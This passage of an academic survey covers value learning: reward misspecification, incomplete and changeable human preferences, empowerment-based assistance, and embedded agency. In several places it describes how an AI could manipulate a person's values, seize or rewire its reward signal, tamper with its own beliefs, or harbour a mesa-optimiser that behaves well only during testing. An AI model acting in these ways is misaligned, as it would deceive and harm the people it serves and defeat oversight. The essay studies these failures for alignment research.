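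*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. An ordinary learner assumes that every push is about something it already represents, so when someone pushes the arm for another reason, it changes its estimates of things the person didn't mean to correct. The robot in this paper also estimates how well its candidates explain the push. If the push would be an inefficient way to serve any of them, the robot barely updates its estimates. In a study in which people corrected a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

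The method suits robot arms because a person can push an arm in many directions, and most pushes don't serve any given candidate well. With two drinks, every choice fits one of the candidates, so only the frequencies can show that something is wrong. A learner that adjusts β to match the frequencies, as in the example with odds of 58 to 1, removes even this sign. Detecting the problem also doesn't settle what the robot should do next. Obeying orders is a sensible fallback if the person is competent and present, but a robot that only obeys can't correct her mistakes.

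Carey found a case in which the check by Milli and colleagues fails. In a version about drinks, a woman always orders decaffeinated coffee, but the robot's model has only one action for coffee, and the robot always makes it caffeinated. The robot correctly predicts "coffee" every time, so it passes the check, stops taking orders and makes the wrong drink indefinitely. The check can reveal missing features only if the robot records the person's actions in enough detail for its mistakes to show.

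### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should treat a hand-written reward function only as evidence of what its designers want. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in those environments)

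The true reward earned is the amount of true reward a robot would collect by maximising the written reward. In one example, designers want a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. They test it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, and they don't think of lava, so their written reward has no penalty for it.

A robot that takes the written reward literally will walk across lava on a new map if that is the shortest route. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that the designers would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or loved it, because their maps had none. It therefore remains as uncertain about lava's value as it was at the start. If it also plans cautiously, giving extra weight to the worst plausible reward functions, it goes around the lava. In simulated environments, this approach helped avoid such side effects.

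Inverse reward design restores some of the uncertainty that deference requires, even if the designers did not foresee the danger. But the robot still needs a feature that distinguishes lava from dirt, and candidate reward functions that depend on that feature. If its sensors record both as "brown ground", lava will make it no more uncertain than dirt does. And a robot that avoids everything its designers never tested will avoid harmless and useful things too.

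### Larger sets of candidates

A more direct remedy is to give the learner more hypotheses. Suppose the tea learner also considers that the woman is indifferent between the drinks, which predicts that she chooses tea half the time. This hypothesis predicts her behaviour slightly better than "prefers tea" does. Its log odds against "prefers tea" rise by an average of 0.02 per choice, so the odds in its favour are only 2.7 to 1 after 50 choices but about 23,000 to 1 after 500. The learner is now right that she doesn't care which drink she has, but it will still miss her wish for company, and may conclude that she wouldn't mind a machine bringing her drinks all day.

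At the extreme, a learner could consider every reward function that a computer program can express. That set would include the person's true one, but nobody could carry out the calculation exactly, and behaviour alone would still not separate her values from her mistakes. Practical work on larger sets of candidates has had to rely on structure that makes them manageable.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20. In the game, a person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and only the person can see the design. The house occupies an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the grid closer to the design and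 loses 1 point if it takes the grid further away.

The assistant never lists the possible goals. It uses a neural network to predict, from what has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, as AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, searches through moves. A standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn prediction and action together was barely helpful.

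Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder to train the assistant. They recorded five people over 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with planning. The network alone built more slowly than people do, while builders trained only to maximise the reward built far too fast and predicted human actions badly. In tests with the combined model, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent.

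They also ran a study in which people built the same house alone, with each of these two assistants and with the human expert. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Some were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often broke the others.

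These results show that an assistant can handle a huge number of goals without considering them one at a time, but not that it can cope when the true goal is missing. The number of candidates matters less than whether they vary in the ways people's wishes do. The experimenters chose each house and showed participants a transparent blueprint of it, so the goal was always a grid of blocks. None of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals describes someone who wants to build the roof herself, would like to see a few designs before choosing, or is enjoying the work and doesn't want it to end sooner. For such a person, doing fewer of the actions herself might be a loss.

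Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by using written task descriptions as the possible goals. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Words can express far more than grids can, including a wish for company. But the assistant would be optimising the judge's reading of the description, and the goal would omit anything the description left out.

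*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. In each round, the person sees her current preference, which may have changed, and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both receive the reward. They start without a shared language, so they have to work out what her actions should signal while also using those actions to earn rewards.

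The number of pairs of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless found efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

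Their assistant doesn't need a set of hypotheses about what the person wants, because it can learn which responses to her actions bring the most reward. Leaving out the right hypothesis is therefore no longer a danger, but the assistant has to observe the reward after every round. This may be reasonable for a company that can measure whether a program passes its tests. In the tea example, the assistant would need a reading of how much the woman valued each break, including the company. A meter that recorded only how much she liked the drink would miss the company, as the original two hypotheses did. The guarantee also requires that the person follow her half of the algorithm, and that her preferences come from a finite set and be fixed in advance for every round, so that nothing the assistant does can change them.

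## When values do not have the form of a fixed reward function

Adding candidates helps a learner only if one of them can be right. The candidates discussed so far have mostly been fixed reward functions, which give each outcome a single number and apply to things the learner can represent. Critics argue that human values don't fit this description because people leave some options unranked, change their values, care about things that exist only in their own picture of the world, and weigh several values against each other in different ways.

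### Options that people cannot rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between staying in a democratic country while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people had such gaps.

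A small bonus shows how a preferential gap differs from a tie. If a person found staying and leaving equally good, an extra $100 for staying would make her prefer to stay. If she has a preferential gap, she still prefers neither. One number per option cannot represent this, because if staying and leaving had the same number, staying with the money would have a higher number than leaving. Suppose instead that each option has two numbers. Staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, leaving scores 2 for freedom and 9 for security, and she prefers an option only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The money raises staying's security score to 2.1, so staying with the money is better than staying without it but is still unranked against leaving.

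Companies that collect comparisons usually make raters pick one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational. Suppose a rater compares three options two at a time, equally often: staying, staying with some free money, and leaving. She always chooses staying with the money over staying without it, and picks at random whenever leaving is one of the options. The Boltzmann model that best fits her answers predicts that she will turn down the free money 18 per cent of the time, though she never does. It also predicts that she will choose staying with the money over leaving 68 per cent of the time, though she does so only 50 per cent of the time. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that random choices like these cannot reveal a person's values, because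 they don't reflect a preference.

In an assistance game, the robot is unsure which utility function a person has but takes for granted that she has one, meaning that, as with a reward function, each outcome can be given a number. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers this assumption a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct weighting to discover. If that is right, a robot that treats a person's hesitation as noise or missing information will keep looking for a ranking that doesn't exist, and may become confident that it has found one.

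Designers can have the system keep a separate score for each value, but Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the difficulty. When the system acts, it must weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask someone. Asking seems right for a decision about emigrating, which is rare and the person's own to make. It is less practical for a content moderation system that must repeatedly balance free expression against safety.

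Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For broader systems, they suggest following norms that suit the system's role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those norms. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such norms can conflict in the same way. For example, an assistant may face two options that neither its duty to be helpful nor its duty to avoid harm ranks decisively. Replacing preferences with norms therefore doesn't remove the objection to assuming that there is always one right ranking to learn.

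### Values that the learner can influence

A learner that can affect a person may gain by steering her towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong argues that this can happen even if her real values never change, because the learner maximises its own estimate of them.

Suppose an AI gives a 40 per cent probability to a person liking a certain drug. The drug is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The AI assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time. It also has a separate model of behaviour, which correctly predicts that anyone given the drug will say they like it. If the AI gives her the drug, it expects her to say she likes it, which would raise its probability that she does to 73 per cent. The AI therefore estimates that the drug is worth about 2.3 to her on average, and gives it to her.

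The error comes from predicting her answer with one model and interpreting it with another. A consistent Bayesian learner uses the same model for both. If it believes that 80 per cent of reports are correct, it expects a yes 44 per cent of the time. Its probability would rise to 73 per cent after a yes and fall to 14 per cent after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these average 40 per cent, which is the probability it started with. If it knows instead that everyone says yes after taking the drug, a yes is no evidence, so its probability stays at 40 per cent. In both cases the drug is worth −1 on average, so the AI leaves her alone.

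The AI has no incentive to extract a convenient answer if the person's values were fixed before it acted and its prior correctly describes how those values lead to what she says and does. Armstrong doubts that designers can supply such a prior. A learner that assumes people are always rational could infer that a person likes a drug whenever someone has forced it on her, since this explains her behaviour perfectly.

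The requirement that a person's values exist before the AI acts also matters. Suppose a designer defines what a person wants as whichever drink she names, and she is undecided between tea and coffee. If the AI brings tea, it has a one-half chance of being right. If it pressures her into naming a drink at random and then brings that drink, it can be right every time, even though each drink still has a one-half chance of being named.

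People's values change, and AI systems can help change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can affect θ at the next step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system scores each step by his values at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

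They also proved a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system that scores each step this way and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if doing so lets it earn a higher average reward in the long run. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

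Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The AI makes her easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The AI holds her to values she might have outgrown |
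| Natural shifts | The one she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those values, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if her values develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one set of values chosen by the designers | The designers have to know which values are right |
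| Unanimous | That of every set of values she could come to have, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

Relying on a person's initial values can serve the person badly, even though it seems the safest way to remove an AI's incentive to change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

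The mathematics can't determine which objective is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with a choir that the man dreads joining but comes to love, the same numbers describe an influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knew every reward function and how each action would change them, so better learning would not remove the disagreement. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it.

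### Things in a person's own picture of the world

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes another difficulty, which he calls the *pointers problem*. People's values are about things in their own picture of the world, and an AI's picture may contain nothing that corresponds to those things.

Suppose a woman leaves out food every year because she wants her grandmother's spirit to be at peace. An AI that models the world as physical objects can represent the food, the house and the woman's brain, but not the spirit. It could try to maximise the amount of food or her confidence that the spirit is at peace, but she wants neither of these, and the easiest way to raise her confidence might be to deceive her. A perfect record of her behaviour and a correct model of how she chooses would not help, because the reward function she acts on refers to something the AI's model lacks.

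A more accurate picture of the world can also unsettle values that almost everyone shares, so the problem would remain even if an AI could safely ignore a value that depends on spirits because spirits don't exist. Spizzirri gives the example of consent. When designers tell an assistant to get users' consent, they mean explicit approval. The assistant may later win people's trust because trusting users are easier to assist, and they may then approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could now mean explicit approval or approval free of manipulation, and the original instruction doesn't specify which because nobody had needed to distinguish them.

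Language models offer some hope here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action helped someone requires working out what she was trying to do, so helpfulness can't be observed in the action itself. They think language models may have learned approximate versions of many such concepts from human writing, though the models still struggle with concepts that combine several others. An AI that understood well what people mean by "spirit" or "consent" would at least recognise that food and explicit approval are imperfect substitutes for them. But that understanding wouldn't be enough for it to decide what to do for the woman.

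### Several values and several people

Some researchers learn a separate reward function for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what each value means in a given setting. They learn this shared meaning first, and then learn how much weight each person gives each value.

They illustrate this with two driving routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so she takes the motorway despite weighting efficiency more heavily. She would switch to the city route if she gave efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. These weights depend on the units of the scores, so a weight of 2 doesn't mean that she cares twice as much about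 efficiency.

This makes a learned reward easier to inspect and allows people to weigh values differently. It doesn't help with preferential gaps, because a weighted sum always ranks the two routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also acknowledge that people may disagree about what a value means. For instance, some think fairness means balanced give and take, while others think it means an equal division of work. Even after a system has learned that two passengers in the same car weigh efficiency differently, someone has to decide which route the car should take.

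### What a reward over whole histories can express

Some of these objections apply only to reward functions that score one state or action at a time. Such a function can't easily reward keeping a promise, because the value of an action today depends on what the person said last week. A utility function that scores whole histories (complete sequences of states and actions) can take the earlier promise into account. If a history also records how the person's values changed, the function can score good changes above bad ones. Defenders of reward functions can therefore fairly say that critics often attack an unnecessarily simple version. But even a utility function over histories can't represent preferential gaps, because assigning each history a single number either ranks any two histories or makes them equal.

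This generality makes learning much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward for doing exactly what a person did fits any behaviour. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reward for making exactly those purchases does not help determine what to buy her next.

In the tea example, a reward function for each cup needs two numbers, one for tea and one for coffee. An unrestricted utility function over 50 days can assign any number to each of the 2⁵⁰ possible histories, about a million billion. The learner has seen only one of these histories, so even if the true values are now among the candidates, it has little evidence for preferring them over the others.

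Useful reward functions are deliberately compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest formats between these and fully general reward functions, such as logical rules about the order of events, which can express promises, and lists of several rewards, which can express preferences that leave some options unranked. Each format makes some values learnable by excluding others, so designers still have to judge in advance what people's values are like.

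### Helping without inferring rewards

An assistant might avoid these problems by not trying to learn what a person values. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it should increase her *empowerment*, roughly how much her actions affect what happens later. The assistant maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ × I(her action at time t; a later state | the current state)

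where γ is the discount factor. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Suppose she is in a corridor and is equally likely to try either of two doors. If both doors open, her choice determines which room she ends up in, and the mutual information is one bit. If boxes block both doors, she stays in the corridor whatever she does, and it is zero. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the boxes without knowing which room she wants.

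Myers and colleagues use her actual behaviour, rather than everything she could do, because it is easier to estimate. Predictable people therefore score badly. If she always tries the left door, her choice carries no information, so the mutual information is zero whether or not the boxes are there. On this choice alone, the assistant gains nothing by clearing the door she wants.

They proved that empowerment is nevertheless linked to reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and γ is close enough to 1, then

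√empowerment ≤ (β / e) × her average reward

so high empowerment guarantees her at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. It thus brings back a rationality model and a prior over rewards, and its guarantee is for the average over all these goals, not for the particular goal she has.

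In experiments, the assistant learned to move blocks out of a simulated person's way in a grid. It did much better than an earlier empowerment method when there were many blocks. Myers and colleagues also tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
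| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant performed best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward did no better than a random one in the ring and much worse than random in the cramped room, so this is weak evidence against reward inference done well.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little control over the result, so the assistant should write them for her and stop when she has a real decision to make. To train the assistant, they cut existing programs at random points. A language model estimated the probability of the text after each cut, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above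 a threshold. The method doesn't require ratings or a guess about what the program is for.

When a language model played the programmer, this assistant raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. They rated its suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

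These results support a modest version of the idea, that an assistant should do the obvious part and leave the rest to the user. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, because the training measured only how predictable the text was. Ellis and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, predictability sets an upper limit on empowerment, so predictable text gives a programmer little control. However, text can be unpredictable without giving her much control. All the tests used competitive programming problems, and the training programs came from a language model rather than people.

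Empowerment deals well with some of the objections in this section. An assistant can help someone keep both of her countries open without ranking them. But the assistant still needs to know what her actions are, and it counts only the differences between futures that its own model can represent, so it still can't take the grandmother's spirit into account. Empowerment also treats control over the future as good in itself. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with what people want, as when a family chooses to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. To avoid standing in their way, an assistant would have to know that they wanted the child, but empowerment was supposed to make that kind of inference unnecessary.

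## Embedded agency and the case for solving it first

All the methods described so far, including empowerment, treat the AI as an observer outside the person's world, which no physical system can be. *Embedded agency* is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about. Some researchers think value learning will not be safe until they understand such agents much better.

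### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller and observes it only on the screen, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change.

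AIXI, a mathematical model devised by Marcus Hutter, describes agents like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. An n-bit program starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could never be part of any environment it considers.

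Demski and Garrabrant call such agents *dualistic*. Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games usually take the same view of the AI. Physical agents differ from this picture in four ways:

- They have no clearly defined inputs and outputs.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of the same kind of parts as everything around them.

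These differences lead to four overlapping groups of problems, which concern decisions, models of the world, successors and subsystems.

### Choosing an action you can predict

Alexei can compare actions by working out what the game would do after each one. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she may be able to predict it if she knows herself well enough. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, cares only about money, and is certain she will take the $10. To find the expected value of taking the $5, she would normally use probabilities conditional on taking it. But she gives that action a probability of zero, so the calculation divides by zero.

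An agent that uses logical proofs can do worse than get stuck. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the $5.
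2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

Löb's theorem implies that anyone who can prove step 4 can also prove P. The agent will therefore find the proof and take the $5 if it has enough time, and thinking for longer would not correct the mistake.

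A little uncertainty doesn't reliably help, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can reason the same way about that 95 per cent. The agent could try each action occasionally and observe the result, but an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can predict how applicants will behave. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would never hire someone who steals whenever they would profit.

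An AI that models people faces a version of this problem. The Boltzmann formula compares the outcome of what a person did with the outcomes of what she could have done instead. An AI that could predict her exactly from physics would give those alternatives a probability of zero, so it would need another way to work out what they would have led to.

### A model that fits inside the world

An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so a complete model of the world would have to include the agent itself. An agent can't fit a full copy of itself inside itself, so the true model is missing from its hypotheses, just as the true reward function may be missing from a value learner's candidates.

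A Bayesian learner keeps one guarantee even when all its hypotheses are false. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner's total prediction error can exceed that hypothesis's error by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long it observes. But Demski and Garrabrant stress that this guarantee covers only predictions. The learner's probabilities can still swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities, such as a person's reward function, can be badly wrong.

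The agent's beliefs can also change the things they describe. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road that is still being built by people who will see the map and make sure the road doesn't match it, so any map will be wrong. An assistant would be in the same position if it told a woman which drink it expected her to choose and she enjoyed proving it wrong.

There are partial solutions. *Reflective oracles* are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. They avoid contradictions by answering randomly where a definite answer would be false. This lets agents reason about each other as parts of the world, but it requires unlimited computing power. Real agents also don't know all the consequences of what they believe. *Logical induction* deals with this by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody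 has yet proved. It requires only that these probabilities can't be exploited by betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

### Delegating to something more capable

An agent that can't do a task alone may build a more capable successor or improve itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *robust delegation* for the problem of making the successor serve the original agent's goals. They include value learning in this problem, as the successor's task of learning the goals of an inconsistent, less intelligent agent.

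To show how hard this is for the successor, they imagine an adult playing an assistance game with a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to seem to have any goal, or may want things that make sense only in a confused picture of the world. By choosing the right questions, the adult could make the toddler appear to want almost anything. An AI might be in the adult's position if it were far more capable than people.

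The original agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. People do this when they plan a driving route and leave the details to their later selves, but this trust is difficult to formalise. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves, it becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, since it always expects to do it later.

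The original agent may also make a small error in describing its goals, which a capable successor can turn into a large one. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, listed here roughly in the order they appear as optimisation gets stronger.

| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example |
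|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly due to chance or other factors | A basketball team chosen for height plays worse than its height suggests |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Someone carries an umbrella to make it rain |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | Someone enjoys each of her first four cups of tea, so her assistant brings forty |
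| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the measure | A program behaves well only during testing |

*Quantilisation* limits the damage by optimising less. The designer supplies a set of ordinary actions whose value the learned reward function overestimates by at most c on average. The AI then chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction f of these actions. Even if all the overestimation falls in that fraction, the average overestimate there is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for the top 10 per cent of actions and 1 for the top 1 per cent.

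A value learner could quantilise without knowing where its reward function is wrong. But someone has to find a trustworthy set of actions and estimate c, and it is tempting to keep reducing f for better results until something fails. Demski and Garrabrant add that an AI that quantilises has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilise.

### Parts with goals of their own

The fourth group of problems arises inside the agent. An AI that builds houses might create a subsystem to design the stairs. If the subsystem is optimized only for the stairs, it may propose plans that are good for the stairs but bad for the house. But if the subsystem has to account for everything that matters about a house, the AI gains little by dividing up the task.

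Designers can examine the subsystems they build deliberately. Machine learning, however, searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. Researchers call such a program a *mesa-optimiser*. Its goal only has to produce good results in training, so the program may pursue something unintended once circumstances change. This risk would remain even if an AI had learned human values perfectly and used them to select the program.

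Testing alone can't rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant consider the much simpler problem of finding a program that always outputs 1. Some programs of a given length output 1 for a very long time before they output 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so in the worst case no feasible test would be long enough. Designers who could read the program might easily see whether it ever outputs 0, but machine learning tends to produce programs that are hard to read.

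### A learner that can alter its evidence

An embedded value learner can change the evidence it learns from. Suppose programmers press a button to reward an AI when it does something they like. The AI would get more reward by seizing the button than by finding out what they want. Hiding or guarding the button would not remove this incentive.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a design change, which they credit to Daniel Dewey, that does remove it. Suppose the box awards 1 point for each cup of tea a person receives. The AI can either make three cups or rewire the box so that it always awards 100 points. An AI that maximizes the reading will rewire the box. Dewey's AI instead predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with the box as it is now. Making tea scores 3, and rewiring the box scores 0 because nobody gets any tea.

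This works only if the box already measures the right thing. If the AI is still learning what to measure, it might tamper with its own learning. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a woman wants tea, which it can provide, and a 60 per cent chance that she wants company, which it can't. By its present beliefs, a cup of tea is worth 0.4. If it rewrote those beliefs so that it was certain she wanted tea, it would then value the same cup at 1. The AI therefore has a reason to rewrite its beliefs if it judges plans by the beliefs it will have afterwards, but not if it uses its present ones.

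Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls this kind of mistake "thinkful wishing". People who make it change what they want to match what they can have, as when someone decides that the grapes out of reach were probably sour. It is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which people change their beliefs to match what they want. A value learner has to update its estimate of the goal when it gets real evidence, but not merely because another goal would be easier to achieve.

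Petersen points out that even an AI that cares about the world, rather than a reading of it, could deceive itself. No AI can track every particle, so it has to simplify, and it will learn which simplifications are useful by how well they help it achieve its goals. Some will actually help, while others will only make it look as though the AI has achieved its goals, and the AI may find it hard to tell which are which.

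There is also a philosophical puzzle about whether a system can learn its final goals at all. Learning requires a standard for judging mistakes, and Petersen argues that this standard would be the system's real final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping the final goal fixed but leaving the system uncertain about what it involves. In his example, an AI must carry out the wishes described in a sealed envelope. It can learn about the wishes without changing its goal, and it has reason not to harm people in the meantime, because the wishes probably forbid it.

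In value learning, people take the place of the envelope. An embedded AI can tamper with them by changing what they want, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of the conspiracy theorist. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*, Hadfield-Menell said that what AI systems show people will shape what those people think is acceptable, and that he was not sure how to handle this.

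One proposed safeguard is to change where feedback comes from. The household robot described by Everitt and colleagues gets a false reading while in the shower. If it could also learn about the shower while somewhere else, for example from a person in the kitchen, it might discover that the reading was wrong. Demski and Garrabrant think this arrangement makes an enormous difference. However, a person who doesn't understand what the robot is doing may be unable to give it useful feedback.

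Critics of assistance games also argue that designers model the AI as an agent, and the AI models people the same way. Both models are only approximately true, since AIs and people are made of ordinary physical parts. Designers can revise their model when it fails, but the AI can revise its model of people only if its program allows it. An AI that learns enough about a person's brain may find nothing there that corresponds to the single chooser in its model. It may also discover its own hardware and begin to predict its own decisions, which raises the $5 and $10 problem again.

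Defenders of assistance reply that this criticism applies to the current mathematics rather than to assistance itself. People can help a tree by watering it and removing parasites, without deciding whether it has goals. A capable AI might likewise help people without treating them as ideal agents. This seems right for everyday help, which often requires only a rough idea of what is good for someone. The argument is less reassuring for an AI that optimises without limit, which would need to know what counts as helping in situations nobody has encountered.

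### The argument for putting agency first

The argument for solving embedded agency first is that a learned goal may be of little use in a system whose reasoning about itself nobody understands. Even with better data about people, such a system might corrupt the goal while improving itself, build a successor that doesn't share it, or run a search that produces a program with a different goal.

Some researchers want to clear up confusion about agency before attempting ambitious value learning, which they still regard as the best outcome. They point out that nobody can yet say what kind of mathematical object human values are, or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another whose picture of the world differs from its own. Until someone can, engineers may improve a value learner's results on a test without knowing whether the test measures the right thing. These researchers also expect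 partial progress to be useful. For example, a theory of how agents simplify the world might help researchers find out what a neural network has learned.

Researchers don't all agree on how to study agency. Much of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has been about idealised agents that prove theorems about their successors. Others would rather start with bacteria, markets and trained neural networks, because they think a general theory should apply to agents that already exist.

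The institute's earlier technical agenda, by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, presented many of the same problems as worth understanding to align AI. Demski and Garrabrant present them as parts of a scientific puzzle. They think researchers are using the wrong basic concepts, because these fail for realistic agents, and that developers who still rely on them will struggle to understand and trust what they build. They doubt that researchers will correct these concepts simply by making AI more capable. They do not expect a future AI's weakness at imagining alternatives to its own actions to cause a disaster.

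The argument is hard to test because Demski and Garrabrant mostly don't try to link each puzzle to a particular failure that the theory would prevent. They also say they haven't tried to settle the longer argument about which conceptual insights AI safety needs.

### The argument against waiting

One objection is that capable systems don't seem to need such a theory. People easily take the $10, and engineers train neural networks without first solving puzzles about self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant accept that people manage, but think this shows that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet explained. They also note that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of these puzzles.

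The evolutionary example supports both sides. It shows that a search can produce intelligence without a theory of agency. But if we view evolution as a search for organisms that reproduce successfully, it produced organisms that want many other things. Success in building capable systems is therefore weak evidence that their builders can control what the systems pursue.

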